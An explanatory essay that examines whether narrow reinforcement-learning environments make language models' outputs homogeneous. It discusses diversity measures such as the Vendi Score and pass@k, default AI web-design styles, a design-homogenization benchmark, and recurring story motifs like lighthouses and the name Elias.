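# Do narrow training environments make language models' outputs generic?

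## What the claim says and how sameness is measured

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write essays, computer code and web pages. Their answers to open-ended requests often resemble one another more closely than different people's answers do. This similarity is called output homogeneity. One explanation is that developers train the models on too few kinds of task, or on tasks that are too similar. If this is right, training on more varied tasks would make the outputs more varied.

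A typical complaint comes from web design. In *The web is losing its personality*, the design engineer Ahmad Shadeed used a single prompt to get a landing page from Claude for a financial company called Ledgerly. The page has a small label announcing a new feature, followed by a short headline, a line or two of reassurance, two buttons and a row of large statistics. Shadeed then kept the layout and changed the words and colours, once for a coffee roaster and once for a dry cleaner. With the page blurred, a viewer cannot tell which business it belongs to. The exercise shows that the layout had little to do with finance, but it does not prove that Claude would give the roaster the same layout, because Shadeed made the changes himself. The complaint is common enough that Anthropic's *Frontend Design*, a plugin for Claude, exists partly to avoid "predictable purple gradients".

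Applied to that page, the explanation has three parts. The tasks developers use in training are few or similar. Training on them gives the model a small set of fixed habits. Those habits then appear in its answers to unrelated requests. The explanation is correct only if all three parts are true, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Varied training might make a model more capable on unfamiliar tasks, and it might also make the model's outputs less alike. These are different effects, though they are easy to confuse. A model that builds a working, accurate page for every business that asks, but always uses the Ledgerly layout, is both capable and homogeneous.

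### How a model learns to build a page

A language model assigns probabilities to text, as Nathan Lambert explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026). Given the text so far, split into chunks called tokens, it predicts the next token, and it produces a whole document by repeating this step. A base model has been trained only to make these predictions. If it is given the opening lines of a coffee roaster's landing page, it continues them the way such pages tend to continue. If it is asked to write the page, it may continue with a second request, because it has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

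Post-training is all the training that follows the base model, and it usually happens in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect requests paired with finished pages and train the model to imitate the pages. If one designer made all the pages, the model learns that designer's style along with the skill. Preference training uses comparisons instead. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common version, each request comes with two pages and a judgment of which is better, and training makes the preferred page more likely relative to the other.

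In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts and a grader scores them. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization, works on a batch of attempts at the same request. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the method subtracts the batch average from each attempt's score and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. Suppose the model builds four pages for the roaster and the grader passes two. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the adjusted scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the first two pages more likely and the last two less likely. The calculation has no term for how much the two successful pages differ from each other.

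The attempts take place in a training environment, which consists of a set of tasks, the actions the model may take on them, and a grader. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, write that the terminology is not fully standardized and the line between "environment" and "task" is somewhat fuzzy. Li and colleagues formally define an environment as a set of possible states, the available actions, rules for how actions change the state and what the model observes, a reward, and a discount on later rewards. For the roaster's page, the state is the project's files, an action is an edit or a screenshot, the observation is the picture or error message that comes back, and the reward is the grader's score.

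Landing pages are hard to grade because they have no equivalent of the pass-or-fail tests used for code. In AI Engineer's *Ending AI Slop* (2026), Thais Castello Branco, founder of the data company Taste Labs, sketches a task that would get around this, but reports no training run. The developer breaks a company's brand into colours, typography, motion, animation and textures, asks the model for a new page, and grades the page against that specification, so copying the existing site earns nothing extra. A coffee roaster's specification might fix the palette and typeface but leave open the order of the sections, the shape of the headline and the row of statistics. The model uses defaults for anything that neither the prompt nor the grader settles, and the complaint about sameness applies most to those defaults.

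Environment diversity is how much environments differ in task, content, tools and grading, not how many there are. Ten thousand landing-page tasks with the same brand specification and the same grader would have very little diversity.

Published descriptions of training environments fit the claim that models practise on a narrow range of tasks. One researcher told Barber and Denain that "code and math are most plentiful", and other interviewees described fast growth in office work, such as filing expense reports or building pivot tables in a copy of Excel. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) describes post-training for agents, models that use tools over many steps, as typically covering "a narrow slice of tasks". Li and colleagues sort existing environments into eight domains, including code, games, tool use and web research; neither prose style nor visual design has its own domain. But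 the leading companies do not publish their training mixes, and Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, which could buy a lot of variety. There is also no settled way to measure that variety. Li and colleagues find that methods for checking whether an environment is correct are well established, while methods for judging its diversity remain under-researched.

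The step from training to fixed habits is easier to observe. *Align While Search* (2025) sent a fine-tuned agent to look for objects in rooms laid out much like those it had trained on, but with the objects moved. The agent repeated the room order from its training in 84.5% of searches. GPT-4o-mini without that fine-tuning was also repetitive, with a ratio of distinct action sequences of 0.21, against 0.5 for the method under test. So training can instill a routine, but some of the repetition was there without it. Because the new rooms resembled the old ones, the result doesn't show whether habits spread to unrelated requests.

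### Three kinds of likeness

"The outputs are all the same" can mean several things, and the roaster's page helps to separate them.

- **One model, one prompt.** Ask Claude for the roaster's page ten times and get ten near-copies.
- **One model, different prompts.** Ask Claude for a roaster, a bank and a dry cleaner and get one layout in three colours.
- **Different models, one prompt.** Ask Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini for the roaster's page and be unable to tell whose is whose.

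*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended requests, measures similarity among one model's outputs separately from similarity between different models' outputs. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of work on output diversity, finds homogenization at both levels and in texts that people write with a model's help.

One kind of sameness can occur without another. Suppose a model gives every coffee roaster the same brown page and every bank the same blue page. Its repeated answers to a prompt are identical, but roasters and banks get different pages. A second model picks at random among five layouts, whatever the business. Its repeated answers vary, but the choice of layout is unrelated to the request.

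Information theory expresses the difference as mutual information, which is how much the output reveals about the prompt. It equals the total variety of outputs minus the variety that remains once the prompt is fixed: I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X), where X is the prompt, Z is the output and H is entropy. For the five-layout model, the two terms are equal, so the mutual information is zero. *RAGEN-2* (2026) applies the idea to the reasoning that agents write during RL. The test takes reasoning from a batch of 64 prompts and checks whether the model would be more likely to write each piece in response to its own prompt than to any of the others. In what the paper calls template collapse, reasoning fits every prompt equally well, and the test's accuracy drops towards chance, which is one in 64, or 1.56%. Shadeed's blurred page is an informal version of the same test.

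Likeness across prompts is the most direct evidence for the claim, because the last link is about habits that carry over to unrelated requests. Near-copies on a single prompt are weaker evidence, since any training that makes a model's most likely answer even more likely will produce them. Likeness between different companies' models supports the claim only if the companies train on similar environments. They may, since Barber and Denain report that vendors sell some environments to several laboratories at once and that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much. But the companies also train on much of the same web text, which would explain the likeness even if environments played no part.

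### Putting a number on it

The most common measure uses embeddings. A separate model turns each output into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that outputs with similar content lie close together. Researchers then compute the similarity of every pair, usually as the cosine of the angle between their vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means nothing in common. Embedding distance is one minus this similarity, and the average distance over all pairs measures how varied the sample is. Self-BLEU, a cruder measure, counts the word sequences that outputs share.

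Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, used both Self-BLEU and embeddings to measure similarity in mathematics exercises and feedback on essays. The models' outputs were more similar to one another than material written by teachers and other people, by 78% on Self-BLEU and 51% on embeddings. The study also sorted the exercises by what students had to do, and the feedback by what revision it asked for. Further training and prompts designed to increase diversity raised variation, but mostly in surface features, and the range of teaching moves did not broaden. An embedding score can therefore improve without a change in what a teacher cares about.

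The baseline matters as much as the measure. Two pages for a coffee roaster will both mention beans, and that overlap shouldn't count as a lack of originality. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) make this objection to *Artificial Hivemind*, which compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, they find that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the "hivemind" is real. Human answers to the same prompt are a better baseline, and Tan and colleagues had them.

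When answers are either right or wrong, researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The gap between pass@1 and pass@10 shows how much a model gains from extra attempts, which is an indirect measure of variety. Suppose two models each succeed on half of their first attempts. The first always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass@10 is also 50%. The second has a 50% chance on every attempt at every task, independent of its other attempts, so its pass@10 is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%.

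*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) uses the gap to compare two fine-tuned agents. One was trained on AppWorld, a set of everyday digital chores, and the other on the wider range of command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. On a modified AppWorld, the narrowly trained agent solved more tasks when each agent had one attempt, but with ten attempts it solved 65.8% and the other solved 69.0%. The same reversal appeared on the original AppWorld. This is what we would expect if the claim were true, though a difference of about three points is modest. Pass@k also can't detect when a model solves a task the same way every time, since repeating a correct solution still earns a perfect score. It can be used for tasks with no correct answer, such as designing a landing page, only if a grader first decides what counts as a success.

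The Vendi Score suits open-ended work better. Friedman and Dieng introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022), borrowing from ecology the notion of an effective number of species. A score of m means that the sample is as diverse as m completely dissimilar items. *VendiRL* (2025) gives the definition in full. Put the pairwise similarities of n outputs in a table K, with 1 on the diagonal; divide by n; find the eigenvalues λ of the result, which sum to one; and take the exponential of their entropy:

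Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

For two outputs with similarity s, the eigenvalues of the table after the division are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If the roaster's page and the bank's page have similarity 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, the entropy is about 0.562, and the score is about 1.75. At similarity 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, the entropy falls to about 0.199, and the score is about 1.22, so the two pages count as little more than one. The effect grows with the sample size, as the same calculation shows for ten outputs in which every pair is equally similar.

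| Similarity of every pair | Effective number, two outputs | Effective number, ten outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 5.35 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The scale runs from 1 to the number of outputs, as *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes in its survey of such measures, so scores from samples of different sizes can't be compared directly. The score also depends on the similarity function. Shadeed's bank and coffee pages would score close to 2 if similarity were computed from their words, which differ, and close to 1 if it were computed from their blurred layout, and neither score would be a mistake. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) argues that people disagree about which differences are meaningful, and that a measure should encode what counts for the people concerned instead of appealing to a universal notion of diversity.

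### Who has made the argument

The published argument is about agents failing on new tasks, not about their successful outputs looking alike. Li and colleagues list diversity among the qualities an environment needs to train agents for a wide range of tasks, and they argue that adding new scenarios and structures pushes agents "towards broader generalization across different contexts". Hanchung Lee (2026) draws the practical lesson in *The Training Grounds*: "You need more kinds of environments, not just more environments." In the early experiments in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, scores rose in the training domain as RL went on but fell in environments the agent had not seen.

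In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, founder of the company Safe Superintelligence, asked why models do so well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and then bring back the first. Sutskever offered two guesses. The first, which Sutskever called the more whimsical, was that RL makes models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused". The second was that companies model their environments on the tests they want to do well on. Patel's reply comes closest to addressing style, although it concerned a programmer's taste in judging a codebase. If excelling at coding contests does not make a model "more tasteful", Patel said, one response is to widen the suite of environments. Patel also offered the opposite response, which is to find a way of learning that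 carries over from a single environment.

Writers who do discuss style blame other causes. Lambert, who works on training language models, says in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid* that the chatty house style of current models comes "almost entirely" from post-training. The claim also concerns post-training, but Lambert lists different causes: style competes with many other goals, it is hard to measure, and averaging many users' preferences suppresses quirks. Lambert even says base models have had too broad an experience to write reliably well. Castello Branco blames the prediction of likely outcomes, together with preference data pooled from people whose tastes differ. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had "screwed up" the writing of GPT-5.2 after putting most of its effort into reasoning and coding, according to Futurism's *Regression to Mean*. Altman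 was talking about quality and priorities, and bad writing is not necessarily generic.

Extending the claim from agents to style is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, because a model's habit of using one layout is much like an agent's habit of visiting rooms in one order. But developers have more reason to notice and fix the agent's habit, because it lowers scores on new tasks, while giving every client the same attractive page may not lower a model's score at all.

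### Rival explanations

Three other explanations cover much of the same ground.

- **Frequent patterns in web data.** Models return what was commonest in the text they learned from, which is Shadeed's own diagnosis, and *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* likewise traces the initial loss of diversity to how developers collect data.
- **Graders' taste for the familiar.** People and models that compare outputs may favour the recognisable one, so that preference training narrows the range; *Generative AI mode collapse* treats severe loss of diversity as a side effect of such training, one that persists because each single output looks better for it.
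- **The training objective itself.** RL can concentrate a model on one of several equally good answers however varied its tasks are, for reasons that lie in the mathematics of the reward and of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

An experiment in *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) gives reason to take the last of these seriously. The researchers built a model that solved database problems in five distinct styles, trained it with RL, and sampled 32 answers to each question. With a standard form of the drift penalty, most answers collapsed into a single style. Switching to another form preserved far more of the variety, without any broadening of the tasks.

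The explanations predict different things. If web data is the cause, a base model should already be repetitive. If graders' taste is the cause, variety should drop during preference training, before the model is trained in any RL environment. If the objective is the cause, adding environments without changing the objective should help little. If narrow environments are the cause, more varied ones should make outputs less alike on requests outside the training tasks, even with the amount of training and the objective held fixed. Several of these causes could easily be at work in one model, so it is useful to ask how much each contributes.

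## Sameness in AI-generated interface designs

Web designers associate two looks with the pages that language models make. The first has a purple gradient, the Inter typeface and three cards in a row, and people were joking about it by August 2025. The second has a cream background, serif type and a rust-coloured accent, and it had reached the *New Yorker* by June 2026. The speed of that change suggests that the looks come at least partly from how companies train their models, since a company can retrain a model in months but the web as a whole changes slowly.

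### The purple look

Open any three AI-generated landing pages, writes West, in *Why Every AI-Built Website Looks the Same (Blame Tailwind's Indigo-500)*, and at least two will have the gradient, Inter, rounded cards and a grid of three feature boxes with icons. West traces the colour to Tailwind CSS, a popular kit of ready-made styles for web pages. Its creator, Adam Wathan, posted a half-serious apology in August 2025. GradientsHub's *AI Color Trend* reproduces the wording: Wathan wished to "formally apologize for making every button in Tailwind UI" the same indigo five years earlier, "leading to every AI generated UI on earth also being indigo." (UI is short for user interface, the screens through which people use a program.)

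The web-data explanation for indigo buttons begins with Tailwind UI, a set of finished buttons and page sections that came in a shade called indigo-500. Tutorials used the shade in their examples, and open-source projects kept it. On this account, AI developers gathered those tutorials and projects as training text, and the models learned indigo as the normal colour of a button. This is the most convincing form of the web-data explanation because it traces a habit to an exact shade, but it is still a reconstruction. It could be tested by counting how often indigo appears in a real training set, or by checking a base model, which should favour indigo before any post-training if the explanation is right.

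The look is also less universal than West's bet implies. Krebs, in *design slop report*, counted design patterns on about 500 sites from Show HN, the part of the forum Hacker News where developers present their projects. Gradients appeared on 28.0% of the sites, a centred headline in Inter or a similar typeface on 23.5%, and a grid of identical feature cards on 20.1%. These shares don't measure how repetitive the models are, because some developers presumably designed their sites by hand, and human designers use gradients too.

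### The cream look

Kyle Chayka described the second look in the *New Yorker*, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Claude Aesthetic*. Slide decks and websites had beige or cream backgrounds, rusty orange accents and large serif headings with italics for emphasis. Subheadings had widely spaced letters, and many pages carried a strip of text like a news ticker. Chayka linked the style to the spread of Claude Design, Anthropic's design tool.

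The strong habit of using cream backgrounds that Chayka described was probably new. In March 2026, dmwyatt's *Claude Frontend Aesthetics Benchmark* gave Claude ten prompts that named a type of page, such as a landing page for a coffee shop, and left the style open. Most of the backgrounds were dark or white. Ten pages is a small sample, but a habit that strong should have shown up in it.

*Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, a guide from the model's developer, Anthropic, describes a "consistent default house style" of warm off-white backgrounds (close to #F4F1EA), headings in Georgia, Fraunces or Playfair, single words in italics, and a terracotta or amber accent. The guide recommends the style for editorial and hospitality work but calls it a poor fit for dashboards, finance and healthcare. The model uses it for slide decks as well as web pages, including in response to requests it does not suit.

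The default is also hard to remove. According to Anthropic, telling the model not to use cream tends to move it to another fixed palette instead of producing variety. Suppose, for illustration, that a model makes 80% of its pages cream, 15% cold grey and 5% something else. If a ban on cream leaves the other proportions as they were, three pages in four will be grey. Anthropic had a similar problem with the purple look. *Prompting for frontend aesthetics* (Rajasekaran, October 2025) includes a prompt telling Claude to avoid Inter and purple gradients. The prompt also warns that Claude still tends to settle on other common choices, such as the typeface Space Grotesk.

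### What the change of look implies

Anthropic's published advice changed quickly. In August 2025, *claude 4 best practices* suggested getting better web pages by asking for more effort and detail, with prompts such as "Don't hold back. Give it your all." By October, Rajasekaran was writing that without guidance Claude makes safe, generic choices, often white and purple pages. The prompt in that guide describes Claude's outputs as "on distribution", meaning close to what is most typical of its training data, which is roughly the web-data explanation.

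The idea that models return whatever is most common on the web fits the cream look less well. If it were right, the purple pages that AI tools had already published should have made purple more likely. Cream pages with serif headings did exist before, and the blog Pixel Envy responded ruefully to the off-white background and rusty orange in Chayka's list of features: "Well, darn." The web can explain how a model learned the style, but not why a model that had mostly produced white and purple pages switched to it within a year.

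One possible explanation for the model's default style is taste inside Anthropic. webdesignhot (2026), a catalogue of design systems, describes the company's own brand as a cream canvas with serif text and a terracotta accent, which closely resembles that style. A smaller coincidence is that Rajasekaran recommended Playfair Display, Crimson Pro and Fraunces for an editorial feel to escape the generic look, and Playfair and Fraunces are now two of the three typefaces in the house style. If the people who chose example pages or graded attempts shared these preferences, training would have pushed the model in that direction. This is a guess, because Anthropic's guide describes the default without giving its origin.

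Designers have offered similar guesses. In *AI Has Come for Serif Fonts*, a June 2026 article, Ali S. Qadeer, who chairs graphic design at the Ontario College of Art and Design, points out that the public associates serifs with scholarship and that Claude's slightly brown background resembles a book page. An interviewee in the article supposes that someone at the labs is trying to make the models good at design. The article also raises the possibility that models train on one another's outputs, making serifs more common. This could spread a style between companies, but something else would have to start it.

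Attributing the sameness to taste inside the company is one way of attributing it to graders. It also overlaps with the claim about environments, because design tasks can cover every kind of business and still reward a single style if one person grades them all by their own taste.

The house style may already be fading. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* mentioned design defaults in its entries for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but not in those for later models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. A benchmark from the design-software company Kombai shows that the later models' designs still lack variety, even if they no longer default to cream.

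### Design Creativity Bench

In March 2026, *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee et al.) called it unclear whether the homogenization others had found in models' writing extended to web design. In October, *Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole et al.) measured homogenization in web design on a large scale.

The study used 80 design tasks, each set for two different businesses, which made 160 briefs in 80 pairs. For example, one brief is for a mortgage application form for a lender called Hearthline, and it includes the borrower's name, address and sums of money. The other brief in each pair has the same goal and type of screen but a different business and content. The briefs don't mention colours, typefaces or layout. Fifteen models from ten companies each made one page per brief, for a total of 2,400 pages, and human designers worked from the same briefs.

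The benchmark reports three scores. Two of them, originality and creative range, are averages of distinctiveness, which runs from 0 for identical designs towards 1 for unrelated ones. Originality compares pages that different companies' models made for the same brief. Creative range compares the two pages that one model made for a pair of briefs. The third score, appropriateness, is the share of yes-or-no criteria that a page meets. One criterion for the Hearthline form, for instance, is that any loan amount must equal $336,000, the price minus the down payment.

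Originality averaged 0.592 between models and 0.764 between a human's design and a model's. Creative range averaged 0.581 for the models and 0.902 for the human designs. Changing the business therefore altered a model's page about as much as giving the same brief to another company's model. When one model designed screens for two unrelated tasks, their distinctiveness was 0.811, still lower than the human figure for two screens with the same purpose.

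Every model's pages met more than 90% of their criteria. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, met 99.2%, slightly more than the human designers' 98.0%. The most common faults were missing controls and sample data with totals that didn't add up.

| Designer | Originality | Creative range | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.646 | 0.472 | 99.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.643 | 0.603 | 97.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.642 | 0.487 | 98.8% |
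| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.637 | 0.628 | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.623 | 0.617 | 97.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.591 | 0.625 | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.587 | 0.505 | 98.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.587 | 0.602 | 93.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.579 | 0.634 | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.576 | 0.596 | 96.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.568 | 0.565 | 97.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.558 | 0.589 | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.557 | 0.574 | 99.2% |
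| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.553 | 0.611 | 96.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.547 | 0.615 | 96.8% |
| Human designers | 0.764 | 0.902 | 98.0% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes first in originality and last in creative range. Originality compares a model's pages with those of other models, while range compares its own pages across different briefs. For example, a model that put a wide timeline across the top of every screen would score well for originality if its rivals all used a sidebar and cards, but badly for range because its pages for a clinic and a garage would both have the timeline. Across the fifteen models, the two rankings are unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.13.

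GPT-6 Astra still ranks first among the models overall because the benchmark's diversity score gives originality a weight of 0.9 and creative range only 0.1. Rusia and colleagues derive these weights from a customer who wants a page unlike a typical AI page already in use. The two pages come from the same model with probability Σs², where s is each model's share of use. The sum is about 0.1, based on figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. This reasoning is fair for that customer, but creative range is more relevant to whether training leaves a model with fixed habits. If its weight is raised to 0.25, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash overtake GPT-6 Astra.

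### How the benchmark compares two pages

A good score for this purpose should respond to changes in arrangement but not in wording, which Shadeed achieved by blurring the Ledgerly page. Rusia and colleagues edited pages and found that raw image embeddings separated cosmetic changes from structural ones barely better than chance. They therefore trained an extra layer on tens of thousands of before-and-after pictures. The layer learned to treat two pictures as alike when an edit changed the text, theme or spacing, and as less alike when it deleted, reordered or regrouped parts of the page.

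Software then cuts each page into segments, such as a navigation bar or a table, and gives each one a weight. Large segments weigh more, and those below the first screenful weigh less. An algorithm matches segments on one page with their nearest counterparts on the other, and leaves a segment unmatched if nothing comes close. Each match adds its similarity, s, multiplied by the smaller of the two segments' weights, w. The sum, divided by the total weight W of whichever page is heavier, is the layout score, and a separate comparison of the two palettes supplies the rest:

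Layout similarity = Σ min(w₁, w₂) × s ÷ max(W₁, W₂)

Similarity = 0.9 × layout similarity + 0.1 × colour similarity

Distinctiveness is one minus the similarity. For example, two order-tracking screens, one for a coffee roaster and one for a dry cleaner, might each have a table of orders with weight 1.0 and a sidebar with weight 0.4. The roaster's screen also has a row of statistics with weight 0.6, and the dry cleaner's has a calendar of the same weight. If the tables have similarity 0.9, the sidebars 0.8, and the statistics and calendar do not match, the layout similarity is (0.9 + 0.32) ÷ 2, or 0.61. With a colour similarity of 0.5, the total similarity is about 0.60 and the distinctiveness about 0.40.

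The same two screens would score 0.35 with identical palettes and 0.45 with completely different ones, so colour can change the result by at most 0.1. The extra layer also learned to discount changes in theme and, in part, letterform. If a model kept its layouts but switched from purple and Inter to cream and Fraunces, the benchmark result would barely change. The benchmark measures layout, so it neither confirms nor refutes the complaints about cream.

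The score matches human judgement reasonably well. Three reviewers looked at two pairs of designs at a time and picked the pair that was more alike. In the 80 cases with a clear collective answer, the score matched that answer 82.5% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with one another about 85% of the time. The language model Grok 4.6, used as a judge, matched it 88.5% of the time. However, when Rusia and colleagues edited pages step by step in a known direction, Grok's score stalled or moved the wrong way in three of the 18 sequences, while theirs passed all 18. In a separate check on 100 new pairs, their score ranked a pair reviewers called distinct above one they called a rehash about 85% of the time.

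### How far the human comparison holds

Rusia and colleagues all work for Kombai, which sells AI products for interface design, so a finding that general-purpose models produce repetitive designs is in the company's interest. They disclose this, and their reviewers judged the 100 new pairs without knowing which model had made which design. The problems with the human baseline are more serious.

The designers adapted designs from public inspiration libraries, including the portfolio site Behance and Kombai's own gallery, to fit the briefs. Part of the human variety therefore came from these libraries, and the models got no such references. The paper defends this difference on the grounds that designers typically work from references, which is true. People also tend to post their more striking work in portfolios, so the human baseline is probably more varied than the average working screen.

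The figure of 0.902 has another weakness: the two designs in a human pair may come from different designers, while both pages in a model pair come from the same model. If one designer drew the clinic and another drew the garage, their designs would differ even if each person always drew the same screen. A fairer comparison would pair one model's page for the first brief with a page for the second brief from another company's model. That number would probably exceed 0.581, which would shrink the gap between people and models by an unknown amount. The differences among the models, whose scores range from 0.472 to 0.634, don't depend on the human designers.

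The human originality score of 0.764 is the distance from human designs to model designs. Rusia and colleagues did not measure how much people differ from one another on the same brief, so the designers could all have drawn the same screen and still scored 0.764, provided it was far from what the models drew. The result shows that the models' designs cluster together, away from these people's work, but not how varied people's designs are.

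None of the prompts asked for variety. Each model used its company's default sampling settings and generated every page without seeing its earlier ones. The scores therefore reflect what a user gets from a plain request, which is the situation behind most of the complaints. A user who asks for something unusual may get more variety.

The choice of screens could push the scores either way. The tasks comprise 18 listings, 18 dashboards, 16 tables, 11 forms, 10 detail pages and 7 settings pages, whereas people complain about the purple look mainly on landing pages. These screens are working parts of applications, where convention helps users, so perhaps good settings pages look alike. Rusia and colleagues reply with the example of a screen for managing staff permissions at a clinic, for which they list 51 defensible structures. Under their assumed probabilities, two independent designers would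 choose the same structure only 3.03% of the time, equivalent to choosing among about 33 equally likely options. But a language model supplied those probabilities by judging how conventional each choice is, so the human designs, which met 98.0% of the criteria, are better evidence that the briefs allow varied designs.

Kombai maintains a live leaderboard for newer models, and an appendix to the paper adds 18 models from companies outside the original ten. These additions show a flaw in the originality measure. Seven of them score above 0.70, well ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but none of the seven meets more than 84% of its criteria. Seed 1.6 Flash, the only one to beat the human figure, scores 0.810 and meets just 73.7%. A page with missing parts easily differs from the others, and the formula adds to the effect because a sparse page can never be very similar to a full one. Originality is therefore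 informative only among models that do the job about equally well, as the first fifteen do. Creative range is a more reliable measure here, since none of the 33 models comes near 0.902. The highest, Command A+, reaches 0.753 while meeting 80.0% of its criteria.

*Mine, Sample, Render* (2026), which presents a method for diversifying outputs, also reports that model-made web pages converge on a very specific look and structure. *Design Theater* (2026) proposes an index of how far design tools converge on the same colours and layouts while presenting them as tailored choices. It warns that a tool's explanation can make a page seem bespoke by naming the client's audience and industry, even when the page uses familiar defaults. A client who sees only that page and its explanation cannot tell that the design is generic.

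### The web was converging already

Web pages were becoming more alike long before language models made any. In *Investigating the Homogenization of Web Design* (2021), Goree, Crandall and colleagues analysed 227,802 images of 10,482 mostly American sites from 2003 to 2019. In their most detailed analysis, they sampled the homepages of 100 large companies every 15 days and compared every pair. To compare layouts, they divided each page into nested blocks and calculated how much they would have to change one page's blocks to match another's.

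The companies' pages grew less alike until 2007 and more alike afterwards. The average layout distance fell by 44% between 2010 and 2019, and the average colour distance fell by 32% between 2008 and 2019. Among popular sites and nominees for the Webby Awards, a web design prize, layouts also converged but colours did not, so the evidence of convergence is stronger for layout.

Goree and colleagues looked for the cause in the pages' code. The code specific to each site had become less similar over time, which rules out simple copying. The sites did increasingly use the same libraries (packages of ready-made code), and the overlap in libraries had a correlation of 0.77 with visual similarity. Both rose over the same years, so the correlation alone proves little, but pairs of sites that shared the library Bootstrap also had more similar layouts. One of the 11 designers they interviewed blamed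 software engineers who moved into web design around 2012 to 2014 and relied too heavily on the frameworks' defaults.

Thousands of people left a good-enough default alone, much as models did with Wathan's indigo button. Web pages were already converging in the 2010s, so a model that learned from them could have picked up a narrow range of layouts even without post-training. The study also found a slight precedent for the cream look, since company sites had moved from coloured backgrounds to off-white ones and photographs by 2016. Its findings add to the doubt about Kombai's baseline, because designers who adapt portfolio pieces may produce much more varied work than the web pages the models learned from.

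Image generators similarly drift towards stock scenes. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected an image generator to a model that describes pictures, and fed each description back in as the next prompt 100 times. Although the starting prompts varied, all 700 runs ended in one of about 12 motifs, such as stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors. Neither raising the randomness nor switching to other pairs of models prevented this. Repetition amplified tendencies that the models already had. The study is most relevant to the suggestion that models train on one another's designs, since a client who asks for one page is not running a loop.

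### Where training comes in

In the benchmark's table, OpenAI's three models rank lowest for creative range, and Anthropic's two rank tenth and eleventh. Since the companies train on much of the same web data, this grouping suggests that something in each company's own process affects how much a model's designs vary. These five models are also the five that meet the most criteria. Five models from two companies are too few to show that the training that makes models reliable also makes them repetitive, and the companies differ in data, graders and objectives as well as in environments.

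The paper *InfiniteWeb* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to build whole websites on which agents can practise. The models tended to give the sites similar visual styles, so the researchers supplied screenshots of real websites as references. Without these, even a set of thousands of practice sites could be visually narrow. However, the agents learn to operate websites, and the paper does not test whether practising on similar-looking sites changes how a model designs one.

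All the evidence on interfaces comes from finished models. Rusia and colleagues note that most researchers attribute the sameness of models' outputs to post-training, while some recent work traces it to the objective of predicting likely text. Their benchmark cannot show which explanation is right. To find out when the range of layouts narrows, researchers would have to give the same 160 briefs to one model at each stage of training, first as a base model prompted with the opening of a page, then after supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on a known set of environments.

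## Sameness in AI-generated text

Language models often repeat the same details when asked for a story. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave four models five bare requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", and ran each request 1,000 times per model. About half of the 20,000 stories contained a lighthouse, and 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words, among them "Elias" and "clockmaker".

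### One request, four models

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened one story with "The lighthouse at the edge of the world did not guide ships" and named the lighthouse's keeper Elias. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". GPT-5.4-Mini kept naming characters Mara, and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, kept using Elara. The table shows how often four of these words occur per million words of each model's stories. The last column gives the same rates for 272,600 amateur stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts.

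| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo 7B | People on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 3 |
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 1 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.03 |

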